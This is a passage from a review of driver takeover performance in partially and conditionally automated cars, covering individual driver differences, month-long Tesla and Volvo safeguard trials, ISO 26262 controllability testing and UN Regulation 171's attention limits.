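Regression models of individual takeovers avoid the problem with group averages. In *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017) fitted such models to 753 takeovers from a series of simulator experiments. The time budget, traffic density and number of earlier takeovers strongly influenced performance. Age, the non-driving task and the car's lane explained only a minor part of the variance.

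Gold and colleagues also tested the models on 729 takeovers from five other experiments, mostly by researchers with no connection to the original ones. The models predicted takeover time, time to collision and the probability of a crash accurately, and braking moderately well. This is much stronger evidence for the models than a good fit to the original drivers. But a model can predict new data well by getting the effects of the situations right, even if it can't predict which drivers will be slower than others in the same situation.

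Gold's doctoral thesis, *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance* (2016), also used 753 takeovers from six experiments. It lists age among the factors with a major role, which is hard to reconcile with Gold and colleagues' later article. The two may have considered different outcomes or models. Only one of the six experiments was specifically about age, so neither conclusion about age is very secure.

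The more important result in Gold's thesis is that the driver was a major source of variance in models that allowed each driver a personal baseline. Knowing a driver's strategies and predispositions therefore improved the predictions significantly. This is compatible with a small effect of age, because two 40-year-olds can differ from each other much more than the average 40-year-old differs from the average 60-year-old.

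Differences between drivers may explain more of the variation in these experiments than they would on the road. Zhang and colleagues point out that all six experiments used much the same scenario, in which two crashed vehicles blocked the lane.

### Experiments with repeated takeovers

Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, 92 tested the same drivers in more than one condition. Many of those research teams therefore had data that could show how consistent drivers were, but an analysis that pools averages can't use it. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish every individual takeover time.

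In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had 38 drivers, with an average age of 28, take over six times each in a simulator. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car. Before the takeover request, drivers had no other task, had a conversation or did a memory task. They finished the manoeuvre 6.5 seconds sooner for the crashed car than for the pedestrian, while the tasks made almost no difference. Azimi and colleagues conclude that takeover behaviour depends mainly on the hazard context.

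That conclusion compares the hazard with the task, not with the driver's traits. Participants filled in a personality questionnaire, but the models of their driving included only the hazard, the task and a baseline for each driver. The outcome was the time from the driver's first control input until the hazard was cleared, rather than takeover time, and a pedestrian who keeps moving may take longer to get past however skilled the driver is.

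The published standard errors make it possible to estimate how much these drivers differed. The uncertainty in one condition's average includes differences between drivers. Those differences largely cancel out in a comparison of two conditions that the same people completed. If almost everyone completed every condition, the intraclass correlation, after removing the effects of hazard and task, is roughly

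1 − (standard error of the difference)² / (2 × (standard error of the average)²).

For the duration of the manoeuvre, this is 1 − 1.21² / (2 × 0.97²), or about 0.2. With so few drivers, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.35. Adding the variance due to the hazard gives these approximate shares:

| Outcome | Hazard | Driver | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of the manoeuvre | 24% | 16% | 60% |
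| Variation in speed | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| Average speed | 5% | 22% | 73% |

The hazard explains somewhat more than the driver for the first two outcomes, but for average speed the driver explains about four times as much as the hazard. "Everything else" is the largest share for every outcome. It combines noise with the interaction because each driver met each combination of hazard and task only once.

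By the same calculation, the intraclass correlation for the number of skin conductance responses, a sign of arousal, was about 0.66. Drivers therefore differed much more consistently in this measure than in their driving. A car that used skin conductance to judge readiness would probably have to learn what is normal for each driver.

The situation can also explain very little. In *The Impact of Situational Complexity and Familiarity on Takeover Quality*, Scharfe, Zeeb and Russwinkel (2020) had 20 drivers take over 18 times each, three times in each of six non-critical motorway scenes. They rated video recordings of the takeovers from 1 (perfect) to 10 (uncontrolled). The number of vehicles relevant to the manoeuvre explained 3% of the variance in the ratings, and familiarity with the scene explained 1%.

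Even so, a scene with six relevant vehicles was rated about one point worse than a scene with none. Drivers can't account for all the remaining variance, which also includes noise, the raters' judgement and other features of the scenes. These results suggest the situation matters less when all the situations are fairly easy.

### Driver traits and the state of the moment

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested whether driver traits predict takeovers as well as measures of the moment do. In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times, with three traffic densities and three levels of a memory task. The researchers used a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees.

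The simplest model used 14 driver characteristics, including age, gender, experience, driving style and trust. Others added *situational awareness* (how well the driver perceived and understood the scene) and *spare capacity* (the driver's capability minus the demands of the task). Both measures combined self-ratings and eye tracking.

| Information in the model | Typical error in takeover time |
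|---|---|
| Driver characteristics | 1.31 s |
| With situational awareness | 1.23 s |
| With spare capacity | 1.15 s |
| With both | 1.12 s |

Adding both measures reduced the squared error by 26%. All ten significant predictors of takeover time were measures of spare capacity, and none was a driver characteristic.

The comparison slightly favors the momentary measures. Traits stay the same across a driver's nine takeovers, so they can't explain why one of those takeovers differed from another. Drivers also rated their capability and the task's demands *after* each takeover, whereas a car would need that information beforehand. Someone who had just been slow may have given a lower rating for that reason.

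It is also uncertain how well these models would work for new drivers. Liang, Kästle and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to nine-tenths of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. This tests the model on new drivers only if all of a person's takeovers are kept in the same tenth. Otherwise, the 14 characteristics can identify a driver, and the model can base its predictions on that driver's other takeovers.

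Traits did better at predicting opinions. Models that used only driver characteristics did about as well as the fuller models at predicting whether people thought they had been given enough time. A trait may therefore matter for whether someone likes a system even if it hardly affects how fast they take over.

The momentary measures also bring only a modest practical gain, reducing the typical prediction error by about 0.2 seconds. In the earlier review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues calculate that the time budgets researchers recommend exceed takeover times by six seconds on average, so a 0.2-second improvement would hardly change how much warning a car should give. The review rates a driver's profile as only "moderately validated" for predicting takeover time, a lower rating than it gives the complexity of the driving situation.

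### Trust and gender

Even trust depends heavily on the situation, although questionnaires often measure it as a feature of the person. In a 2025 experiment on risk, trust differed between drives by 1.78 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is the ordinary spread of people's ratings, the difference between two such drives would account for about 44% of the variance in trust. Openness accounted for 28% among Li's students. A trust rating after one drive may therefore depend on the drive as much as on the driver.

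Findings on gender are inconsistent and don't justify a general claim that men or women supervise better. In Liang and Kästle's experiment, gender was the most important predictor of whether drivers thought they had enough time, with men tending to want more, but it did not significantly predict takeover time. Among the owners in Nordhoff's survey, men felt safer but did not reliably trust the car more. Vasta and Biondi found a link between gender and looking away, but by comparing whole samples.

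### Situations that drivers choose

On the road, drivers decide whether to hold a phone, and they partly choose their speed, their distance from the car ahead and where they switch on the assistance. When researchers assign these conditions instead, the variance they attribute to the situation includes differences that drivers would create themselves.

Two drivers who are equally fast under the same conditions can still have different average takeover times if one holds a phone 40% of the time and the other 5%. If holding a device adds 1.33 seconds, as in the within-study analysis, the first driver will be nearly half a second slower on average. This difference would disappear in an experiment that assigned both drivers the same phone use.

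This matters most at Level 2. Only 62 of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis came from Level 2 experiments. Takeover time at Level 2 was 1.62 seconds in the mixed-effects model, about half a second less than in the comparable Level 3 case. But participants in a Level 2 experiment usually know that they have to watch the road and that someone is recording them. The pooled data are therefore a poor guide to how much drivers differ in vigilance when they are alone in their own cars.

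### Small shares of variance and rare crashes

A trait can explain little of the variance in takeover times and still make a large difference to the risk of a very late takeover. Suppose takeover times follow a bell curve and a trait correlates with them at 0.2, so it explains 4% of the variance. The table compares drivers one standard deviation above average on the trait with drivers one standard deviation below. A takeover fails if it takes longer than some limit.

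| Failures among all drivers | High scorers | Low scorers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 13.5% | 6.5% | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.04% | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.016% | 0.003% | 5 |

The trait makes a larger relative difference when failures are rarer, because a small shift in the average changes the far end of a bell curve proportionally more than the middle. If one takeover in 1,000 fails overall, more than 99.8% of the high scorers' takeovers still succeed, but a fourfold difference in risk could mean many crashes across millions of takeovers.

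The calculation assumes that the slowest takeovers are extreme versions of ordinary ones. Some probably have a different cause, such as sleep, and the traits that make those more likely may not be the traits that add a few tenths of a second in a simulator. For example, a tendency to doze off on long drives might have no effect on the average takeover time of alert volunteers.

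## Trials of safeguards on the least attentive drivers

If a minority of drivers account for most of the very late takeovers, a safeguard can improve the average without helping the drivers who need it most. Few trials report results for those drivers separately. The most informative trial followed 14 drivers for a month, and one driver had three-quarters of the lockouts.

### What a car can measure

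Level 2 cars monitor the driver's attention in two main ways. A torque sensor measures the turning force on the steering wheel as a sign of whether the driver's hands are on it, so it can't detect a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it. Some cars instead have touch sensors, which need only contact. A driver-facing camera tracks the driver's eyes or head as a sign of whether the driver is watching the road.

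Steering wheel torque is a poor measure of attention, as the NTSB noted after the Williston crash, and monitoring it causes false alarms when a driver is watching the road with both hands off the wheel. A camera that monitors the driver avoids these errors, but it can't detect daydreaming.

Monitoring must also handle very different kinds of inattention. The MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise. In Texas, the driver was searching for navigation information on the car's screen. In Pennsylvania, the driver was impaired and distracted, and phone use contributed to the crash.

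### From reminder to lockout

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied Autopilot in 2020 Tesla Model 3s, which at the time monitored drivers by torque alone. When the car detected too little steering force, it went through up to four stages:

1. A message on the central screen asked the driver to turn the wheel slightly, and a blue light flashed on the screen. There was no sound. This stage lasted up to about 15 seconds.
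2. A red icon appeared, the light flashed faster and a short tone sounded. This stage lasted up to about ten seconds.
3. Two short tones sounded.
4. A continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the drive.

The car sometimes cut a stage short or skipped it.

Carmakers often start with mild alerts to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. But a driver who is looking elsewhere won't see a silent message, and a car at 120 km/h travels 500 metres in 15 seconds. One of Nissan's hands-on systems gives a visible and an audible alert after about six seconds of disengagement and pulses the brakes after about 21, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. IIHS wants every system to start slowing the car within 35 seconds.

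Earlier experiments that Mueller and colleagues cite give some support to escalation. Politis and colleagues (2013) found that people were more likely to respond when an alert combined several senses, such as sight, sound and touch. On closed test tracks, Llaneras and colleagues (2017) found that some drivers stayed disengaged long enough to need the last-resort measures. But Atwood and colleagues (2019) found that people quickly get a sense of how long they have before a reminder starts. A predictable sequence can therefore teach drivers how long they can ignore the car without losing the assistance.

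### Four weeks with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people aged 25 to 58, 12 of them men, who had never used Level 2 assistance. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. 98% of the reminders stopped at the silent first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
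| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of first-stage reminders | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

The fall in escalated reminders is encouraging, although its size is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 23% to 83%). Drivers ended first-stage reminders sooner but did not get a hand to the wheel any faster, so perhaps they had learned how much force the sensor needed.

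First-stage reminders rose by 26%, but this total combines two opposite changes. Reminders appear to have fallen from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles for drivers already touching the wheel, and to have risen from about 50 to 190 for drivers with both hands off. The estimates come from multiplying the reminder rates by the share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel, and they are rough because analysts couldn't see the hands in about a fifth of the recordings. They suggest that drivers learned how to hold the wheel so that the sensor could detect it, and that they could let go until the next reminder. By week 4, drivers who let go after a reminder also did so about a second sooner than in week 1.

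Around the time of the reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by nine percentage points, but the share spent looking at the car's screen fell by eight, so the total time spent looking at the road and mirrors changed little. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) is therefore only partly right in reporting that drivers also looked away from the road more at these times. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side, so these figures do not show how attentive drivers were over whole trips.

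### Is a driver who answers the alert attentive?

The table shows what drivers were doing in the ten seconds before and after a reminder.

| Share of time | Before a first-stage reminder | After it | Before an escalated reminder | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands off the wheel | 48% | 35% | 33% | 17% |
| Looking at the road or mirrors | 77% | 74% | 62% | 50% |
| Doing non-driving tasks | 26% | 23% | 49% | 47% |

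The reminders to hold the wheel worked to some extent, but they did not increase drivers' attention to the road. During first-stage reminders, drivers looked at the road even less (56% of the time), largely because the message was on the central screen. The figures for escalated reminders are less certain, since analysts could judge gaze in only 30 of 72 cases, and none of the before-and-after differences for these reminders was significant.

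The need to answer can still make drivers safer by shortening their lapses. Suppose a driver can notice a hazard up to three seconds after it appears and still respond safely. Six three-second lapses are then harmless, but in a single 18-second lapse, any hazard that appears in the first 15 seconds is noticed too late. This assumes that the driver fully takes in the scene between lapses, but the young drivers in Samuel's experiment needed at least eight seconds to return to anticipating hazards normally. Short lapses separated by only a second or two of looking up may therefore amount to one long lapse. IIHS similarly warns that brief lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value.

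Answering an alert is evidence that a driver is awake and can respond to the car, but only weak evidence that the driver knows what the traffic is doing.

### The driver with 12 lockouts

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, another had two, two had one each, and the other ten had none. Chance is a very poor explanation for this. Even if the first driver had covered a third of all the Autopilot miles, and lockouts were equally likely on every mile, that driver would get 12 or more of the 16 less than once in 1,000 such trials. Reminders in general were also unevenly spread, averaging 276 per driver with a standard deviation of 381.

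The published weekly totals of lockouts fell from nine to four, two and then one. This driver must have had at least five in the first week and at most one in the last, because the other three drivers had only four lockouts between them. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing and lockout deter people prone to repeated, prolonged disengagement.

That may be right, but the trial had no comparison group without lockouts, so the driver might have improved just by learning the timing of the reminders. The paper also doesn't give this driver's weekly mileage, and fewer miles would mean fewer lockouts. Sensor errors may also have caused some of the lockouts. Analysts could see the driver's hands in nine cases, and in eight of them at least one hand was on the wheel when the sequence began. A person who holds the wheel lightly and ignores a message on a screen could be locked out without being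 unusually inattentive.

Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds. They may have wanted to carry on as before, or they may not have understood the message.

This is still the only study here that follows an extreme driver through a car's full set of safeguards, and it includes only one such driver. Finding one among 14 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 0.2% to 34%. If the share is one in 14, a study would need about 140 people to find ten such drivers, and it would have to report their results separately.

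### Hands on the wheel in the Volvo trial

Reagan and colleagues report mostly group averages for the month-long Volvo trial, so we can learn little from it about the least attentive drivers. But Volvo strengthened its reminders before the last group began, so the trial helps test whether drivers who keep their hands on the wheel are paying attention.

Before that update, the reminder had neither a red stage nor repeated tones. Group C, who drove after it, took their hands off the wheel for only about four seconds at a time with Pilot Assist on, compared with Group A's average of 5.4 seconds in the first fortnight and 11.1 in the second. Yet Group C did other things for about a third of its time with the system on, in episodes that lasted 18 or 19 seconds on average. Group B kept at least one hand on the wheel virtually all the time, but its time on other tasks still rose sharply, mainly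 through activities such as eating and grooming.

Stronger reminders may have kept group C's hands-off episodes short, but they did not stop the drivers from doing other things. The groups differed in too many other ways for this to be evidence that the update made distraction worse. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may have led group C to take up other tasks sooner. In the Tesla trial, drivers whose reminders escalated had also typically driven more miles with Autopilot. The least attentive drivers may therefore be among those who use the systems most, in which case a limit that works only for occasional users would have little value.

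### Letting the driver share the steering

A car can make it easier for the driver to stay involved, rather than respond only after the driver becomes inattentive. Ford's and Nissan's systems do this by continuing to help when the driver steers within the lane, but Tesla's and GM's do not.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports figures from the survey of 1,260 owners described earlier. Owners of systems that share steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing a truck close to their lane, and 48% less likely if the truck had been weaving. Mueller suggests that people become reluctant to steer if they have to keep reactivating the system afterwards.

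These are average differences in what people said they would do, and they may not apply to the least attentive drivers. Everyone in the survey had just watched the truck on video. A driver reading a message doesn't know the truck is there, so easier steering doesn't help until something makes that driver look up. Volvo's updates also allowed more manual steering before Pilot Assist's lane-centring became inactive, and group C was still often busy with other things. Shared steering seems more likely to help a driver who is watching but reluctant to intervene.

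### Time budgets fitted to the driver

Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, proposes adjusting the warning at Level 3 to the driver and the situation. The car would predict how long the takeover will take, add a buffer, measure how well the takeover went and use the result to adjust the next budget. The basic formula is

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

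In the 57-driver simulator experiment described earlier, buffers of about five to six seconds gave the best combination of safety and comfort. With a 5.5-second buffer, a driver expected to need three seconds to take over would get 8.5 seconds' warning, and one expected to need six would get 11.5. A fixed ten-second warning would leave the first driver seven seconds to spare but the second only four.

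Underestimating the takeover time is more serious than overestimating it, because an underestimate may leave the driver without enough time, while an overestimate mostly reduces comfort and efficiency. The buffer protects against ordinary underestimates, since the models' typical error was just over a second. It would not protect a driver who takes ten seconds longer than predicted, and an average error is a poor guide to how often that happens with the slowest drivers.

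The best buffer length is also uncertain. Liang varied the traffic and the memory task, and the buffer was the time left after the driver had taken over. Drivers with different buffers therefore also differed in how quickly they took over, which could itself have affected how safe and comfortable the takeover was. Researchers would need to assign buffers at random to isolate their effect.

Liang limits the method to situations the car can predict, such as roadworks or the end of the motorway. There is no spare time to allocate when the car ahead brakes suddenly.

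Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, propose a more personal version. The car would store each takeover with the driver's age, gender, personality and trust in automation, the non-driving task and the traffic. Before a new takeover, it would reuse the time budget from the similar past case that went best. Afterwards, it would correct that budget by the difference between the new takeover time and the old one. For example, if the old case had a budget of eight seconds and a takeover time of three, and the new driver took five, the corrected budget would be ten seconds.

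Mostafavi and colleagues are still testing the framework. If no past case is similar enough, the car allows only four seconds, which they call conservative but which is less than Liang's recommended buffer alone. A very old driver, or one with an uncommon combination of traits, could therefore get the shortest warning. A driver who never responds also provides no takeover time to add to the car's data.

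### The same strict limits for everyone, or limits that adapt

The alternative to personalisation is to give everyone the same early reminders and rapid escalation. Mueller and colleagues think this might give drivers less opportunity to become distracted, but they haven't tested it. They also suggest adapting the sequence of reminders within a trip, based on how often reminders have occurred, how far they escalated and what the driver did afterwards, though they call this idea speculative.

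Strict limits protect a new user from the first trip. An adaptive system first has to identify who needs protection, and nine of the 16 Tesla lockouts happened in the first week. But strict limits also give every driver false alarms. In the Tesla trial, 52% of first-stage reminders, or very roughly 140 per driver in a month, came when the driver had a hand on the wheel. These were false alarms about hand position, though some surely came when the driver was looking away from the road.

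Adapting safeguards to each driver could either reduce or increase false alarms for careful drivers. If a car tightens its limits after every escalated reminder, a driver whose light grip the sensor keeps missing will get more and more reminders, so sensing has to improve before safeguards are personalised. A safer form of adaptation would set a strict minimum for everyone and only tighten it, so that no driver could earn permission to look away for longer by behaving well.

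False alarms can also lead people to switch the assistance off. The harm this does depends on how much the assistance improves safety. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, IIHS's Jessica Jermakian says the institute sees no safety benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring but does see more distraction. If so, a careless driver who switches the system off because of the reminders may be safer. Group C spent about half as much time on other tasks when driving manually. But someone who texts just as much in either mode would lose the steering help, and careful drivers might be the first to tire of unnecessary reminders. None of these trials measured how many people stopped using a system because of its reminders.

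Adapting safeguards to each driver intrudes more on privacy than applying the same limit to everyone. A car can apply a uniform limit without identifying the driver, and a torque sensor records little beyond the force on the steering wheel. Mostafavi's framework needs a lasting record of each driver's traits and past takeovers, and Mostafavi doesn't say who could see it. Some of that record may be unnecessary, because driver characteristics added little to Liang's predictions of takeover time once the model included the driver's spare capacity at that moment. This favours adapting to the driver's current state over storing a personality profile, though measuring that state still involved eye tracking and questions to the driver.

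Strict attention limits do not help a driver who watches the road but reacts too slowly, because this driver never breaks them. A longer time budget could help at Level 3, as it seems to have done for the older drivers in Newcastle. At Level 2, the car may fail without warning, which leaves no time budget to extend. Keeping a longer distance from the car ahead would give a slow driver more time in some of these cases, even if the car does not detect its own failure.

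## Which drivers standards and regulations are written for

The designers of a safeguard have to decide how slow or inattentive a driver it should allow for. Standards and regulations partly determine this, often without describing the driver they are written for.

### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars. Developers who follow it imagine a malfunction, such as steering assistance that suddenly pulls to one side. They rate how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it would matter, and its controllability, meaning whether the people involved could still avoid the harm.

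| Class | Meaning | Share who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control | Less than 90% |

The limits are not entirely firm. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the 90% figure from an annex of examples and notes that developers still have to make many assumptions.

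The three ratings together set a safety level from A to D, which determines how rigorously the developer must guard against the malfunction. If a malfunction could kill someone in a situation that occurs on almost every drive, C3 leads to level D, C2 to C and C1 to B. A developer therefore has less work to do if it can show that drivers would cope.

A 99% success rate can mean that every driver fails one time in 100, or that one driver in 100 fails every time. Both cases are class C1, but in the second the same few people are in danger whenever the system malfunctions.

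The consultancy Kugler Maag explains that controllability refers to the abilities of average drivers, and that developers have to define "average driver" themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the percentages, because developers can't infer much about the slowest 1% from how an average driver copes. The engineering firm Protean Electric says in *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) that it is unclear how developers should build the evidence for the rating they choose.

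The standard also assumes a driver in good condition, which leaves out anyone drunk or half asleep. ISO's *Road vehicles* excludes special equipment, such as systems designed for drivers with disabilities, from the standard's scope. The standard covers malfunctions, but the Tesla at Williston was working as designed when it failed to brake for the lorry. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from the limits of a working system.

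### Twenty successes in twenty drivers

The usual method for testing controllability comes from a European code of practice for driver assistance. Three projects called RESPONSE, which ran from 1998 to 2008, produced the code, according to EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022). No law requires carmakers to follow it; they apply it through what RESPONSE calls "self-commitment".

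Under the code, a carmaker can stage the malfunction with at least 20 ordinary drivers who don't expect it. If all 20 keep control, this counts as evidence that at least 85% of drivers would, which is enough for C2.

If only 85% of drivers could cope, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers would all succeed would be 0.85²⁰, or about 3.9%. That is below the conventional 5% limit, so if all 20 succeed, the carmaker can reject the possibility that the true share is 85% or lower. But 85% is less than the 90% in the definition of C2, and all 20 drivers are quite likely to succeed if the true share is somewhat higher than 85%.

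| True share of drivers who would cope | Chance that 20 out of 20 succeed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A malfunction that 5% of drivers can't handle would pass this test more than a third of the time. The test can also be too harsh, because a malfunction that only 1% of drivers can't handle would fail it 18% of the time.

To support a claim about a share *p* at the same 5% level, the number of drivers needed, all of them successful, is

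*n* = log(0.05) / log(*p*), rounded up.

This gives 29 drivers for 90%, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. If one driver fails, the 99% claim needs 473 drivers. According to the code, proving C1 statistically takes too much effort. Developers commonly rely on expert judgement to distinguish C1 from C2.

Testing the same people repeatedly does not solve this problem. Fifteen tries by each of 20 drivers produce 300 results, but if some drivers are consistently slower than others, the results still describe only 20 people.

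### Why more volunteers would not help

The calculation assumes a random sample of the people who will use the system. Suppose that 5% of owners look away for so long that they would fail the test, that all other owners would pass, and that the inattentive owners are a tenth as likely as the others to volunteer. About 0.5% of the volunteers would then be inattentive. A test of 299 volunteers would have roughly a one-in-five chance of recording no failures, which would support a claim that 99% of owners can pass when the true figure is 95%. Testing 10,000 volunteers would give a precise estimate of the 99.5% pass rate among volunteers, but that rate would still be too high for owners.

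A more serious problem is that inattentive owners who do volunteer will probably watch the road on a test track with an engineer beside them. If they all do, the test will show no failures, however many people take part.

Testers can partly avoid this problem by making ordinary volunteers inattentive, for example by having them read a long message before the malfunction. This would show whether a driver who isn't watching can recover, without testers having to find people who don't watch when they are alone. Only recordings of private driving can show how many owners aren't watching at any moment.

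The code's successor, written for more automated cars, at least covers differences between drivers. L3Pilot's *Draft and results from pilot application of draft CoP* has one section on controllability and tests with customers and another on driver training and how users vary.

### The attention limits in UN Regulation 171

The main international rule for Level 2 systems is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that oversees vehicle regulations. It came into force in September 2024 and applies in countries that have adopted it. Cars with these systems must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. The table gives the longest the car may take to respond when travelling faster than 10 km/h. The times in brackets apply if the car can confirm that a driver with both hands off the wheel is watching the road.

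| Latest response | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s (10 s) |
| Stronger request with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s (20 s) |
| Alert to take control without assistance | 13 s | – |
| Car starts the procedure for a safe stop | 18 s | 25 s (30 s) |

At 120 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in five seconds and 600 metres in 18. These limits are still much tighter than those in the cars in the month-long Tesla trial. The first request to look at the road must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, unless the car can ensure that the driver has seen the signal. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count as looking at the road.

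A determined driver could try to stay just inside the limits by looking away for 4.9 seconds, glancing up for 0.2 seconds and looking away again, which would keep their eyes off the road 96% of the time. To address this, the regulation requires a glance back to last long enough for the situation, and at least 0.2 seconds. It also requires carmakers to have a strategy for repeated short glances away. But each carmaker chooses its own strategy, so protection against this kind of driver may vary between brands.

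The lockout rule is weaker. It requires carmakers to make the system unavailable only after prolonged inattention has triggered the stopping procedure more than once, and only until the car is next started. Carmakers may be stricter, and in the Tesla trial a single complete sequence caused a lockout. But under either rule, the driver who had 12 of that trial's 16 lockouts could have started every trip with the system available again.

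According to the introduction to the UNECE regulation, current monitoring systems can't directly detect daydreaming, and the better an assistance system is, the less closely drivers are likely to supervise it. Carmakers must therefore take effective measures against "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and they may not describe the system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do.

The regulation is much vaguer about drivers' ability than about their attention. It requires that the car's actions, including those resulting from a failure, remain controllable, taking into account the driver's potential reaction time. The clause doesn't specify that time, the share of drivers who must be able to keep control, or their age group. A carmaker could assume a 30-year-old driver or an 80-year-old one, and it would be up to the approval authority to object.

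Two further provisions make the least attentive drivers hard to distinguish from the rest. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an *overall* risk higher than that of manual driving in comparable situations, so a benefit to most drivers can offset a greater danger from a few. Carmakers also have to report every year how many times their cars started the stopping procedure and how far they drove with the system active. Because these figures are totals, a thousand starts of the procedure could come from a thousand drivers who had one each or from 50 who had 20 each, and the two cases would call for quite different remedies. Authorities could ask for the number of drivers involved, since the regulation lets them agree on additional information with the carmaker.

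### More assistance, and questions about evidence

The parties to the regulation adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), covers manoeuvres that the car starts by itself away from motorways, and periods without prompts to hold the wheel. It also strengthens driver monitoring.

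At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the changes replied that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. This reply did not include the evidence the two countries had asked about. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that hands-off driving and car-initiated manoeuvres would bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving. China was still developing its own national standard for these systems.

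Other new rules apply to driver monitoring more generally. The same United Nations forum has adopted one regulation on systems that warn of prolonged visual distraction (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026) and another on drowsiness (GlobalAutoRegs, *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, 2026). Both build on existing European Union rules. Warnings that also work in manual driving would reach drivers who text with or without assistance on.

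### American recalls and ratings

The United States doesn't approve car models before they go on sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can press for a recall if it finds a safety defect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and controls. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because crashes had continued in cars that had received it. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. An optional safeguard mainly protects drivers who want it, and those who most need it are probably among the first to switch it off.

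IIHS's safeguard ratings are voluntary, like those of its European counterpart Euro NCAP, but they are also aimed at misuse. Of the first 14 systems IIHS rated in 2024, 11 were poor and only one was acceptable. IIHS allows up to 35 seconds before the car must start slowing down, about twice the United Nations limit for a driver whose eyes are off the road.

Standards and regulations still largely leave out impaired drivers. An American law calls for all new cars to have impairment detection by 2027, but NHTSA told Congress in February 2026 that it knew of no in-vehicle technology that could passively measure alcohol in the blood or breath, Motor1 reports. IIHS nevertheless plans to give its highest award only to vehicles with features that detect signs of impairment.

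### A licence to supervise

Regulation 171 sets requirements for cars, not drivers. Carmakers must provide free information about their systems. UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that anyone reads or understands this information, though a driving test could check whether drivers understand it.

In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues asked what a test of drivers' use of these systems should contain. They studied eight Dutch driving assessors, who train prospective examiners. Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen that showed the road ahead, while a hidden driver in front imitated a Level 3 system in real traffic jams. The assessors were allowed to look away, and they thought aloud during the drive. The researchers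 then used a language model to find themes in the transcripts.

Over drives that averaged 73 minutes, the eight assessors received 88 takeover requests and took control another 43 times without one, often because the car was holding up other traffic. Apart from a few lapses, such as a brief look at a phone, they kept watching the road. From their comments, the researchers propose that a candidate should:

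- check the mirrors, blind spots and road ahead before making any control input;
- look for the reason for the takeover request;
- take over unasked when the car's behaviour disrupts the traffic;
- confirm whether the car or the driver is in control after each change.

The first criterion suits a traffic jam better than an emergency, where a full look around before braking could take most of the available time. The second depends partly on the car. Even the assessors were sometimes puzzled by a request because they could see no reason for it.

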